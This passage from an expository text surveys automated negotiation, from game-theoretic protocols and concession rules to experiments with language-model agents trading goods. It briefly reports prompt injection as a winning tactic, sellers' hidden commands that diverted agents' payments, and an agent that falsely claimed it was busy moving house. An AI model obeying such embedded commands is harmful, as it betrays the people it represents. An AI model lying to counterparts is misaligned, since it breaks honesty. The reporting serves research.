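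The strategy is not stable when the agents' risks are equal at the last step. Suppose only two deals remain, one worth 6 to Ana and 2 to Ben and the other worth 2 to Ana and 6 to Ben. Their risks are equal, so both concede, the protocol flips a coin between the deals, and each expects 4. But if Ana knows that Ben will concede, she can stand firm and get 6. If Ben also stands firm, they both get nothing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein restore stability by having agents randomize between conceding and standing firm at the last step. In this example, each stands firm with probability 1/2. Neither can then gain by switching strategies, but a quarter of these negotiations fail and each agent expects only 3. They also prove that the original strategy is stable if agents can propose lotteries over who does what, instead of only fixed deals.

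### When it pays to lie

Zeuthen's strategy requires each agent to know what every deal is worth to the other. The agents could exchange this information before they start, but they might lie. Whether an agent can gain by lying depends on what they are negotiating about. Rosenschein and Zlotkin distinguish three classes of negotiation, which they call domains.

In a task oriented domain, such as delivering letters, each agent has a list of jobs and can hand some of them to others. Doing a job has a cost but no side effects on other agents. An agent's utility from a deal is the cost of doing all its original jobs itself minus the cost of the jobs it does under the deal.

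In a state oriented domain, each agent wants the world to be in a certain state, and its actions have side effects that can hinder or help other agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a couple with one car. Either could drive to work, but not if the other has taken the car. If she takes it to a baseball game, however, she clears the garage, where he wants to do carpentry.

In a worth-oriented domain, agents assign each state a value instead of classing it as a success or failure, so they can settle for part of what they want. For example, robots that push tiles into holes of different values might agree to fill only some of the holes.

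Before Rosenschein and Zlotkin's 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*, researchers in distributed AI mostly assumed that agents shared a goal. IFAAMAS (2026), a foundation for research on autonomous agents, gave the book its influential-paper award for bringing game theory to the design of protocols for self-interested agents.

Their best-known example of a profitable lie comes from the letter domain. Suppose that Ana and Ben each have a delivery robot at a depot on an 8 km ring road. Ana has letters for the houses at kilometers 1 and 5, and Ben has one for kilometer 4. Alone, each robot would travel 8 km. One robot could deliver all three letters in an 8 km trip, so if both owners are honest, they flip a coin to decide whose robot goes. Each saves 4 km on average.

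Suppose Ana hides the letter for kilometer 1. Her remaining letter would take only 6 km, so Ben cannot expect her to make an 8 km trip. Based on what Ana declared, the only efficient deal that leaves neither of them worse off is for Ben to deliver both declared letters, which takes him no farther than delivering his own. Ana secretly delivers the hidden letter in a 2 km trip. She saves 6 km instead of 4, and Ben saves nothing.

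The lie works because there are few ways to divide three letters. If the agents can agree on a lottery with any odds, they will choose the odds that give both the same apparent gain. Let q be the probability that Ana delivers the declared letters. She appears to gain 6 − 8q, and Ben gains 8q, so q = 3/8. Ana's true expected distance is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 km. She saves 3.75 km, less than the 4 km she would have saved by being honest.

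An agent can also invent a letter, for instance to a distant house, so that the other agent will not ask it to do more. This lie is risky under a lottery because the other agent may be assigned all the deliveries and ask for the letter. A large enough penalty for being caught then deters the lie. But an agent that can write the letter on the spot avoids detection, and this kind of lie sometimes benefits the agent even under a lottery.

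Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, identify a condition under which no lie of any of these kinds pays. The domain must be concave, which means that an extra set of tasks Z never adds more cost to a large set of tasks Y than to a smaller set X contained in it:

c(X ∪ Z) − c(X) ≥ c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y).

The agents must also negotiate over all-or-nothing lotteries, in which one of them does all the work. The cost condition holds when agents share database queries. It also holds when they deliver letters on roads that form a tree, but not on every road network.

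This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite, which applies when the agents are unsure whether a trade is worthwhile at all. In these task domains, doing the work together never costs more than doing it separately. The result for task domains also assumes that everyone knows the cost of every set of tasks and can check that the others did the work they took on, so it does not cover two firms that keep their costs secret.

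### Conceding as the deadline approaches

Firms usually keep their costs secret. In a system for British Telecom, agents for different departments and outside suppliers negotiated over the price, quality and timing of services needed to prepare a customer's quote. The agents did not know each other's utilities or whether any deal was possible. In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) concluded that such agents cannot calculate an optimal agreement, and gave them simple rules for conceding instead.

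The best known of these rules depends only on time. Let T be the agent's deadline. At time t, the agent has given up the fraction

α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β)

of the distance between its most ambitious demand and the least it will accept. The constant κ sets the opening offer, and κ = 0 means that the agent opens with its most ambitious demand. The exponent controls the pace. Agents with β below 1 hold out until late and are called Boulware agents, after a General Electric executive known for take-it-or-leave-it offers. Agents with β above 1 are called conceders.

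Suppose Ana wants a payment of 5 from Ben for the swap and, because of her outside option, can accept no less than 1. With κ = 0, her demand at time t is 5 − 4(t/T)^(1/β).

| Share of time used | Stubborn Ana (β = 0.2) | Steady Ana (β = 1) | Yielding Ana (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 4.88 | 3.00 | 1.52 |
| 90% | 2.64 | 1.40 | 1.08 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

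Halfway to the deadline, the stubborn agent has given up 0.5⁵, or 3%, of its range, and the yielding agent 0.5^0.2, or 87%.

An agent accepts any offer that is at least as good for it as the counter-offer it was about to make. If Ben uses the same formula to raise his offer from 1 toward 5, a stubborn Ana and a yielding Ben agree on a payment of 4.6 after about 62% of the time before the deadline. Two yielding agents agree on 3 after 3% of the time, and two stubborn agents agree on the same payment after 87%. Stubbornness therefore gains nothing against an equally stubborn agent, and it leaves little time for a delayed message to arrive. If both agents are stubborn but Ben has half as much time as Ana, he pays about 4.9.

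Faratin and colleagues describe two other families of rules. An agent can base its concessions on how much of some resource remains, for example conceding more slowly when many suppliers are competing for its business. It can also imitate its opponent. If Ben raises his offer by 1, Ana lowers her demand by 1, so she does not concede to someone who isn't conceding. Agents can also combine rules by averaging the demands they produce. If the time-based rule gives a demand of 4.8 and imitation gives 4, an agent that gives the time-based rule three times as much weight will demand 4.6. The weights can change during the negotiation.

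These rules do not have the guarantees of Zeuthen's strategy. An agent that follows them may wait unnecessarily or concede more than it needs to, and theory alone cannot determine which rule will do best against unknown opponents. But the rules require no knowledge of the other side and almost no computation, and researchers still build on them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) bases its offer protocol for language-model agents on this model.

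### Modeling the opponent

When a deal has several terms, knowing what the other side wants can benefit both agents. Faratin and colleagues score such a deal by adding up the scores of its terms, each multiplied by the term's importance to the agent. Suppose Ana and Ben negotiate over the payment and the delivery day, and want opposite things on both. Ana weights the payment at 0.8 and the day at 0.2, while Ben weights the payment at 0.4 and the day at 0.6. If they settle halfway on both terms, each scores 0.5. If Ana gets the payment she wants and Ben gets the day he wants, Ana scores 0.8 and Ben scores 0.6.

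To find this deal, Ana has to learn Ben's weights from his offers. A simple method is to count how often he changes each term, assuming that he changes a term less often the more he cares about it. A Bayesian method starts with a probability for each set of preferences Ben might have, then raises the probabilities of the sets that make his offers likely.

Offers can be ambiguous, however. Suppose Ben opened at 1 and has reached 2 by half-time. He may be a steady agent who will pay at most 3, because 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. He may also be a fairly stubborn agent (β = 0.5) who will pay up to 5, because 1 + 4 × 0.5² = 2. Ana has to keep negotiating to find out which he is. When three quarters of the time has passed, his offer would be 2.5 in the first case and 3.25 in the second. Ben can also mislead her deliberately, by insisting early on a delivery day he does not care about and later giving it up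 for a lower payment.

Researchers have tested such methods since 2010 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), in which different teams' programs negotiate with one another. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a 2022 entrant that uses two statistics to classify its opponent's tactics and adjusts its bids accordingly. It also lists among the notable approaches Dave de Jonge's MiCRO, a strategy with no opponent model. MiCRO ranks all possible deals by its own utility and works down the list, making a new offer only if its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. De Jonge reported in 2022 that MiCRO beat the strongest entrants from several earlier editions, and argued that the competition's standard two-party scenarios had been too simple. Success in those scenarios is therefore weak evidence that elaborate opponent models are worth building.

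Stubborn strategies have also done well. In a practice run in May 2026, reported in SCML's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026), a plain Boulware strategy came first of five with an average score of 5,075, ahead of the default agent with 4,862. This gap is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the Boulware agent's average, which is about 270, so the order may be due to chance. The Boulware agent also scored nothing in at least a quarter of its 280 negotiations, while the default agent never scored below 446, so an owner who negotiates once might reasonably prefer the default agent.

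Stubbornness also helped agents trained on human bargaining data. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes an experiment in which Green and Plunkett (2022) trained neural networks on past eBay negotiations. As buyers, these agents did better than people because they made more aggressive opening offers and bargained for longer.

The latest competition ended in Bremen on August 20, 2026, with separate leagues for two-party negotiation, supply chains and negotiation with people. The two-party league scored agents on both the agreements they reached and how well they deceived their opponents (ANAC, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026*, 2026). Rosenschein and Zlotkin, by contrast, had looked for rules under which agents would not benefit from lying. Because the league rewarded deception, its results can help designers learn how to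 fool an opponent model, but they do not show how much agents would deceive if only the agreement counted. For 2027, ANAC (2026) plans a fourth league in which a person and an agent negotiate as a team against a third party.

### Negotiating with reasons

All these methods assume that agents' goals stay the same throughout the negotiation. Zlotkin and Rosenschein contrast their work with that of Katia Sycara, who studied how agents can persuade one another to change their goals. In argumentation-based negotiation, agents exchange reasons as well as offers. They can explain a refusal, dispute a claim, or back a proposal with a promise or a threat.

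Suppose Ben wants to play at a wedding on Saturday, so he values his guitar at 12 instead of 2. He values Ana's bicycle at 7, so he would lose 5 by swapping. Ana values the guitar at 6 and the bicycle at 4, so she can pay him at most 2. No offer of money can produce a deal. If Ben just refuses, Ana learns only that he wants more. But if he tells her about the wedding, she might reply that the band has a spare guitar. If he believes her, his guitar is worth 2 to him again and he gains 5 from the swap. She could also offer to collect the guitar on Sunday, which adds a new term to the negotiation.

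Researchers often make such exchanges precise with a framework that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which others. In its most cautious version, an agent accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this with the rest. Ana's argument, "The band has a spare," attacks Ben's, "I need my guitar on Saturday." If Ben replies that the spare is broken and nothing attacks that reply, the agent accepts it, rejects Ana's argument, and then accepts Ben's original reason.

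The framework determines which arguments survive, but not whether they are true or which ones an agent should bring up. If Ana made up the spare guitar, Ben agrees to a swap expecting to gain 5 and loses 5 instead. Such negotiations are also much harder to analyze, because Nash's and Zeuthen's results depend on a fixed set of possible utilities, and here any message may change what a deal is worth or which deals are possible. A designer can sometimes prove that a strategy is stable when the set of offers is limited, but cannot list all the strategies to compare when agents can give any reason they like. The designer can still guarantee that a dialogue will end, for example by forbidding repetition and limiting the number of arguments, but this does not predict what the agents will agree on.

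## How language models bargain

A Boulware agent concedes by a formula, so its owner can calculate in advance what it will demand at any moment. The owner of an agent built on a language model instead writes instructions in ordinary words, called a prompt, and the model generates each message from the prompt and the conversation so far.

Suppose Ana writes, "Get a good price for the bicycle, but stay friendly, because Ben is a colleague." She has not told the agent that the bicycle is worth 4 to her, or how much money she would give up to stay on good terms with Ben, so the agent has to guess both. Language models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a price of 3 in one run and 4 in another.

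Nobody can derive the result of a negotiation involving language models the way Rubinstein derived the result of his bargaining game, so researchers run many negotiations and measure what happens. An agent may get a better price because of its model, its instructions or the market's rules. Researchers can separate these causes only by changing one and keeping the others the same.

### Project Deal

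In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market for 69 employees who had volunteered to let agents trade their belongings. The company's model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend. A program called on the agents in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal, and the agents could not consult the employees they represented.

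Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees later exchanged their goods according to one of the all-Opus markets, but they learned which one only after they had rated the results of all four.

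In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the mixed markets, the same person closed about two more deals when represented by Opus than by Haiku. Comparing prices for the same item across all four markets, Anthropic estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizable, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, for example, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

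The employees did not notice the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. The difference is hard to notice because an owner sees the price an agent got but not the price a better agent would have got.

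The volunteers were colleagues at one AI company and had little reason to be ruthless. Haiku's deals were only simulated, so nobody lost money by having the weaker model. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trades. If Opus was better at finding promising trades, the price estimates may overstate how much better it haggled. Anthropic knew what each item was worth to each person only from short interviews, so it could not calculate how many worthwhile trades the agents missed. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another falsely claimed that it had replied late because it was busy moving house.

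### How much depends on the model

To measure what agents miss, a researcher has to fix the values in advance. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, did this with a supply contract. A seller makes goods for 30 each and a buyer resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40. They take turns proposing a quantity q and a total payment T, for up to ten rounds, and both know how much each of them discounts later rounds. The seller's profit is T − 30q. The buyer's expected profit is

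60 × E[min(D, q)] − T,

where D is the uncertain demand and E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell.

Suppose demand follows a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 40 units. On average, the buyer will sell about 36 of them, for 2,161. Making the 40 units costs 1,200, so any payment between 1,200 and 2,161 leaves neither side worse off. A careless buyer that expects to sell all 40 would predict revenue of 2,400 and might agree to pay 2,200, losing 39 on average.

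In equilibrium, perfectly rational agents settle in 1.25 rounds on average. If the buyer moves first, it makes an offer that reveals its demand, and the seller accepts. If the seller moves first, it proposes a contract that only a high-demand buyer will accept. A low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer, which the seller accepts.

Liang and Xu tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and had each negotiate with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, before discounting for delay, captured 95.4% of the possible gains. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, partly because sellers who moved first usually proposed about 60 units, midway between the best quantities for the two kinds of buyer, instead of a contract that would have revealed which kind they faced. After discounting, the agents kept only 66% of the possible gains, compared with 96%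 in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat this result as a stress test, because the discounting existed only in the prompt and a round between programs takes seconds.

Loss-making deals are a more practical concern. The agents were instructed to refuse them, but 19.2% of negotiations between each company's weakest models ended in such a deal. The rate was 0.6% for the middle models and zero for the strongest. Almost all of these deals involved GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) or Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), neither of which reasons step by step before it answers. These were also the oldest models in the test, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of reasoning and general ability. In most cases the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue, like the careless buyer above. A short program that calculates the expected profit before the agent accepts would catch this mistake.

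The model also affects who gets the larger share. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 negotiated with the weaker GPT-5-mini, it got 52% of the gains as the buyer and 65% as the seller, while GPT-5-mini got 35% and 48% in the same roles. This is consistent with Project Deal and with a study reported in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, in which weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equals. But strength predicted shares poorly when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept 27% of the gains when it sold to the strongest models of the other two companies, and 9% when it sold to a copy of itself. A firm that picks a negotiating agent by its general test scores could therefore choose badly.

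All nine language models also divided the gains more equally than Rubinstein's model predicts. The more patient agent still got more, but patience had a weaker effect than in theory. A patient buyer facing an impatient seller should get about 91% of the gains but got 71%. An impatient buyer facing a patient seller should get 13% but got 40%. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but the four factors in their calculation explain only 15% of the total variation. The company that made the language model is not one of those factors.

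### How much depends on the instructions

The agents in this experiment discounted later rounds only because the prompt told them to, so an owner can give an agent a discount factor that differs from the true one. When the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better as buyers if the prompt gave a lower one, possibly because they then settled in fewer rounds. None of the models gained on average from a false factor as sellers. In Rubinstein's model, a buyer that appears less patient gets a smaller share, so an owner relying on theory alone would not have tried giving a buyer a lower factor.

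Project Deal found no clear benefit from telling an agent to be aggressive. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but the employees they represented had also asked for higher prices in the interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell. However, the employees chose their own instructions, and Anthropic had Claude sort these into aggressive and not aggressive. Such a coarse comparison among 69 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

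*Agentic Interactions* (2026), by the economists Imas, Lee and Misra, offers evidence to the contrary. Participants wrote a detailed playbook for an agent buying a used Toyota and another for an agent selling one. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more if their agents won more of this surplus, and they could test these prompts in as many simulated negotiations as they liked. Other participants negotiated the same sale with each other.

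The agents' results varied at least as much as those of the people who negotiated for themselves, even though everyone had the same goal. When the researchers matched agents with different opponents, the results depended systematically on who had written the prompt. The writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about these traits. A numerical summary of the prompts' wording explained 63%. Using better models made little difference.

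These results are compatible with Project Deal's. A playbook can specify an agent's first offer, how fast it concedes and when it walks away, while an aggressive tone doesn't specify any of these. Project Deal's prompts also came from similar interviews by the same model, which may have evened out differences in the owners' skill at writing instructions. Imas and colleagues call this skill "machine fluency" and expect it to become a source of inequality.

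Some prompts exploit the opponent being a language model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated with one another. Liang and Xu report that it involved 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, one highly effective tactic was prompt injection, in which an agent's message contains text that the other model treats as a command. Bargaining theory has no equivalent. In Rubinstein's game, an offer can influence the other player's choices but cannot replace that player's strategy.

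### Markets with many sellers

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which up to 100 customers' agents deal with 300 businesses' agents. A customer might want tacos from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, questions them in free text, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The customer's utility is

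value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If tacos cost $10 on average, buying them for $9 at a restaurant with outdoor seating is worth 20 − 9 = $11. Buying them for $8 at one without is worth −$8.

When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. With an ordinary text search, as the number of restaurants listed rose from 3 to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

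The agents also tended to take the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business. They rarely chose the third. Sellers in such a market gain more by replying quickly than by lowering their prices. Gresik and Satterthwaite proved that private information causes less inefficiency when there are many traders, but their result relies on rules that compare the traders' bids. A customer whose agent pays the first acceptable seller gets little benefit from the other 299. This bias comes from the models, but a protocol could limit the damage by making agents collect proposals until a deadline before they accept one.

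Some businesses in the experiment put false claims or disguised commands in their descriptions. Commands to choose a particular restaurant often diverted all payments to it when the customers' agents used GPT-4o or either of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. These were 2025 models, so the exact rates are out of date, but the results show that agents under the same protocol can differ greatly in how easily sellers deceive them.

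### How much depends on the protocol

Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment without conversation, so that the agents exchanged only numbers. The agreement rate fell slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of possible gains captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. Most models divided the gains much as before, which suggests that their bargaining behavior does not depend on persuasive language. One exception was GPT-5-mini, whose share as a buyer against a copy of itself rose from 42% to 51%.

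In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether stricter rules help. Two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. In the basic version, the first agent values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the second agent's values are reversed. If each gets all of the good it prefers, their total utility reaches its maximum of 400. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but yields 300, or 75% of the maximum.

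The agents negotiated under three conditions, with 30 trials of each. In the first they simply talked. In the second, every message had to be an offer, an acceptance or an exit, in a fixed data format. In the third, a program also checked each message before passing it on. It tested whether:

- the message contained all the required fields;
- the turn number was one higher than the last;
- the deadline was unchanged;
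- the two agents' latest claims to a good added up to no more than all of it;
- an agent that made its own terms worse twice in a row had given a reason.

The program returned rule-breaking messages to their senders. It delivered offers that were worse for the sender than the previous offer, but flagged them as possible mistakes. These rules are odd for bargaining because agents in the monotonic concession protocol reach agreement by making offers that are worse for themselves, and two agents that both want 60% of a good would break the rule on claims if a program applied it literally. The program also does not check whether an offer is wise, and it cannot detect manipulation in a correctly formatted message.

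| Model | Condition | Trials with agreement | Average share of maximum utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free dialogue | 90% | 0.75 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol | 100% | 0.76 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol with checks | 100% | 0.78 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free dialogue | 93% | 0.76 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol | 100% | 0.84 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol with checks | 100% | 0.83 | 0.058 |

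The last two columns cover only trials that ended in agreement. Much of the protocol's apparent effect on the agreement rate comes from how the researchers counted. They used a program to detect agreements in the free dialogues, and when they read the three Llama 3.1 8B dialogues counted as failures, they found two agreements the program had missed. The corrected rate is 29 out of 30, or 97%. In the third dialogue, the agent had written "ACCEPT" beneath its own counter-offer. The protocol prevents that confusion by tying every acceptance to an earlier offer by the other side, so for this model it mainly made agreements easier to identify.

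Llama 3.1 8B still did not trade well. Its agreements stayed near the 75% that an equal split gives in the basic version, while Llama 4 Scout's improved from 76% to 84%. Albayaydh and Zhao stress that the checks made results more consistent. The checks nearly halved the standard deviation for Llama 3.1 8B, but the protocol without checks had raised it above the level of free dialogue. For Llama 4 Scout, it fell only from 0.066 to 0.058, which could be due to chance.

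They also ran a sealed-bid auction with three bidders, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. As with the delivery vans in the Contract Net, no bidder can gain by misstating its value. In all 30 trials with each model, the item went to the bidder that valued it most, at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. These errors did no harm because the next-highest value was only 65. A bid of 75 would have lost to a rival's bid of 85, even though the item was worth buying at that price, and a bid of 100 would have beaten a rival's bid of 95 and made the winner overpay by 5.

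Honest bidding is the best strategy under the auction's rules, but the rules don't guarantee that a model will bid honestly. Llama 4 Scout always did, though it may have repeated the number in its prompt without understanding the incentive. An auction in which winners pay their own bids would help show whether it understood, because an honest winner there gains nothing.

In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs and all agree on the same assignment within six rounds. They succeeded in 1 of the 24 trials run before the researchers reached their usage limit for the model. The prompts required the strict data format even for dialogue that was supposed to be free-form, so these trials can't be used to judge whether a protocol helps. They do suggest that success between two agents may not carry over to three.

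A protocol can also add a step after the agreement. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. Once a pair had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised contract, which took effect only if both accepted. A buyer in a hurry has reason to hide the urgency while negotiating the price, because the seller could demand more. After the agreement, the buyer can safely reveal it, since either side can insist on the original deal.

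Both people accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs. It almost never changed the price and mostly added terms about things like payment dates and the transfer of the domain. People who had this extra step were 0.74 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who did not, although some of the difference may come from the attention they received in the interview. The method works only for pairs that have already made a deal, so it cannot recover the trades that private information prevents in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

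## Reallocating many resources through a series of deals

When dozens of agents hold hundreds of items, they can rarely settle everything in one agreement. They trade in small groups instead, and each deal starts from the allocation the previous one produced. Nobody plans the sequence, and it may stop at an allocation far worse than the best one available.

Endriss and colleagues analyze when this happens. Their agents compare each proposed deal only with what they hold now, and never take a loss in the hope of a better deal later.

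### Types of deals

The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, who studied agents that reallocate tasks, distinguished several types of deals:

- One-item deal: one agent passes a single item to another, as when a manager in the Contract Net awards a task.
- Cluster deal: one agent passes several items to another.
- Swap: two agents exchange one item each.
- Multiagent deal: any number of agents take part, and each passes at most one item to each of the others. This allows circular exchanges, which Ceragioli, Degano and colleagues (2024), in *A Logic for Policy Based Resource Exchanges in Multiagent Systems*, describe in a form of linear logic, where a proof uses each assumption exactly once.
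- Combined deal: any number of agents move any number of items.

One-item deals are easy to search. With 10 agents and 30 items, each allocation allows 9 × 30 = 270 of them, compared with about 10³⁰ deals of all types. But agents limited to one-item deals may be unable to reach a better allocation. Suppose Ana owns a pair of loudspeakers. Her room is small, so she values the pair at 5 and a single speaker at 4. Ben wants stereo sound, so he values the pair at 10 and a single speaker at 0.

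| Allocation | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana holds both speakers | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each holds one | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben holds both | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If Ana sells one speaker, she loses 1 and Ben gains nothing, so no price suits both. A cluster deal that moves both speakers raises the total to 10, and any payment between 5 and 10 leaves both agents better off.

Ben could instead buy one speaker for 1.5 and hope to buy the other later. Dunne (2011) explains in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* that a cautious agent would refuse such a deal because it can't rely on the other side to propose a later one that makes up for the loss. Ben would own a speaker that is useless by itself, and Ana could ask almost 10 for the second one. If he agreed, he would have paid more than 11 for a pair worth 10 to him.

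### Why deals with payments reach the highest total

Side payments can make a deal individually rational exactly when the deal raises total utility. To prove one direction, suppose some set of payments satisfies everyone. Then each agent whose holdings change gains more utility than it pays, and no other agent loses money. The total gain in utility therefore exceeds the sum of the payments, which is zero.

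Suppose instead that a deal raises the total utility of n agents by G. Let each agent pay its own gain minus G/n. The payments add up to G − G = 0, and every agent ends up better off by G/n. For the speakers, G is 5, so Ben pays 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. Ana's gain is −5, so her payment is −5 − 2.5 = −7.5, meaning she receives 7.5.

The main theorem follows from this: if agents can make deals of every type, any sequence of individually rational deals eventually ends at an allocation with the highest possible total utility. Sandholm first proved this for tasks. The sequence must end because each deal raises the total, so no allocation repeats, and n agents can hold m items in only nᵐ ways. It can't end below the highest total, because moving straight to a best allocation would still raise the total and so would be another individually rational deal.

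The theorem is useful because it covers every sequence of deals, so no early deal, however short-sighted, can put the best allocation out of reach. It would be unsurprising if the theorem showed only that agents can reach this allocation, since a single large deal could always do that. Agents that run out of time also stop with a higher total than they started with.

The agents still have to find these deals and agree on a price. Private information can prevent this even when only one item is for sale. The agents also need enough money. If Ben has only 4, he can't buy the speakers, even though they are worth twice as much to him as to Ana. Endriss and colleagues question the assumption of unlimited money in a model of resource allocation, since money is itself a resource.

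### Deals without payments

Without payments, Ana keeps her speakers and the total stays at 5. Endriss and colleagues show that agents can still reach a Pareto efficient allocation. They call a deal cooperatively rational if no agent loses and at least one gains. Every such deal raises the total, so a sequence of them has to end. If it ended at an inefficient allocation, some other allocation would help an agent without hurting anyone, so the agents could make another cooperatively rational deal by moving there.

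This argument requires agents to accept deals in which they only break even. For example, an agent must be willing to give away an item it has no use for. When payments are possible, the recipient can offer a tiny sum for the item instead.

Early deals matter more when agents can't pay each other. Suppose Ana has a lamp worth nothing to her, 1 to Ben and 10 to Carla. If Ana gives it to Ben, he won't give it away, so the total value stays at 1. If she gives it to Carla, the total is 10. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient. With payments, Carla could buy the lamp from Ben.

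Suppose agents instead accept a deal whenever it raises the lowest utility among the agents taking part. Endriss and colleagues prove that any sequence of such deals ends with the worst-off agent as well off as possible. In one example, two agents have utilities of 3 and 7, and a swap changes these to 12 and 5. The rule allows the swap because the lowest utility rises from 3 to 5, even though the second agent loses 2 and the gap between them widens. If the second agent were self-interested, it would refuse. The rule suits agents whose owners have agreed to share something fairly, such as an observation satellite they paid for together.

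### When one-item deals are enough

One-item deals can fail with the speakers because Ana values the pair at less than the sum of the speakers' separate values, while Ben values it at more. Utilities are additive if every bundle is worth the sum of its items. Endriss and colleagues prove that when all agents have additive utilities, one-item deals with payments always reach the highest total utility. In this case, the total is the sum of what each item is worth to its holder. If a higher total is possible, at least one item must be worth more to another agent than to its holder, and selling it to that agent raises the total.

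Ana and Ben's original trade was of this kind. They could have split it into two sales, with Ben buying the bicycle for between 4 and 7 and Ana buying the guitar for between 2 and 6. Without money they would have to swap both at once, because whoever gave first would be worse off after that step. One-item deals without payments do reach the highest total if utilities are additive and each item is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent, as when an agent's plan either requires an item or doesn't.

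*Simple Negotiation Schemes for Agents with Simple Preferences*, by Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, investigates which utilities besides additive ones make one-item deals sufficient. An agent may also assign some value to holding nothing, but if a designer admits any further utility function alongside these, agents can get stuck in some cases. If the designer knows that the items fall into groups of at most k, and that only items in the same group affect one another's value, allowing deals of up to k items is enough. In a market for speakers that come in matched pairs, k would be 2.

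### Deals that agents cannot break up

If a designer knows nothing about the agents' preferences, any limit on the size of deals could keep the agents from reaching the best allocation. Take any deal in which five agents reshuffle 30 items and that cannot be split into two deals with no agents in common. Suppose each agent gets a utility of 1 from the bundle it would hold after the deal. Every agent except Ana also gets 1 from its current bundle, and all other bundles are worth 0.

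The total is now 4, and the deal would raise it to 5. Any other way of reaching 5 would require some agents to take their new bundles while others kept their old ones, which is possible only if the deal can be split into smaller deals. This deal can't be split, so it is the only one that raises the total. Endriss and colleagues prove that any unsplittable deal can be necessary in this way, with or without payments. The result still holds if extra items never make an agent worse off. A protocol that limits the number of agents or items in a deal therefore fails for some preferences, even if the agents have unlimited time.

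### Very long sequences

Agents restricted to small deals may also reach the best allocation only after an enormous detour. In an example of Dunne's, Ben starts with four items, and the total utility depends on which of them Ana holds:

| Items Ana holds | Total utility |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 2, 3 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 6 |
| 2, 4 | 7 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 |
| Any other combination | 0 |

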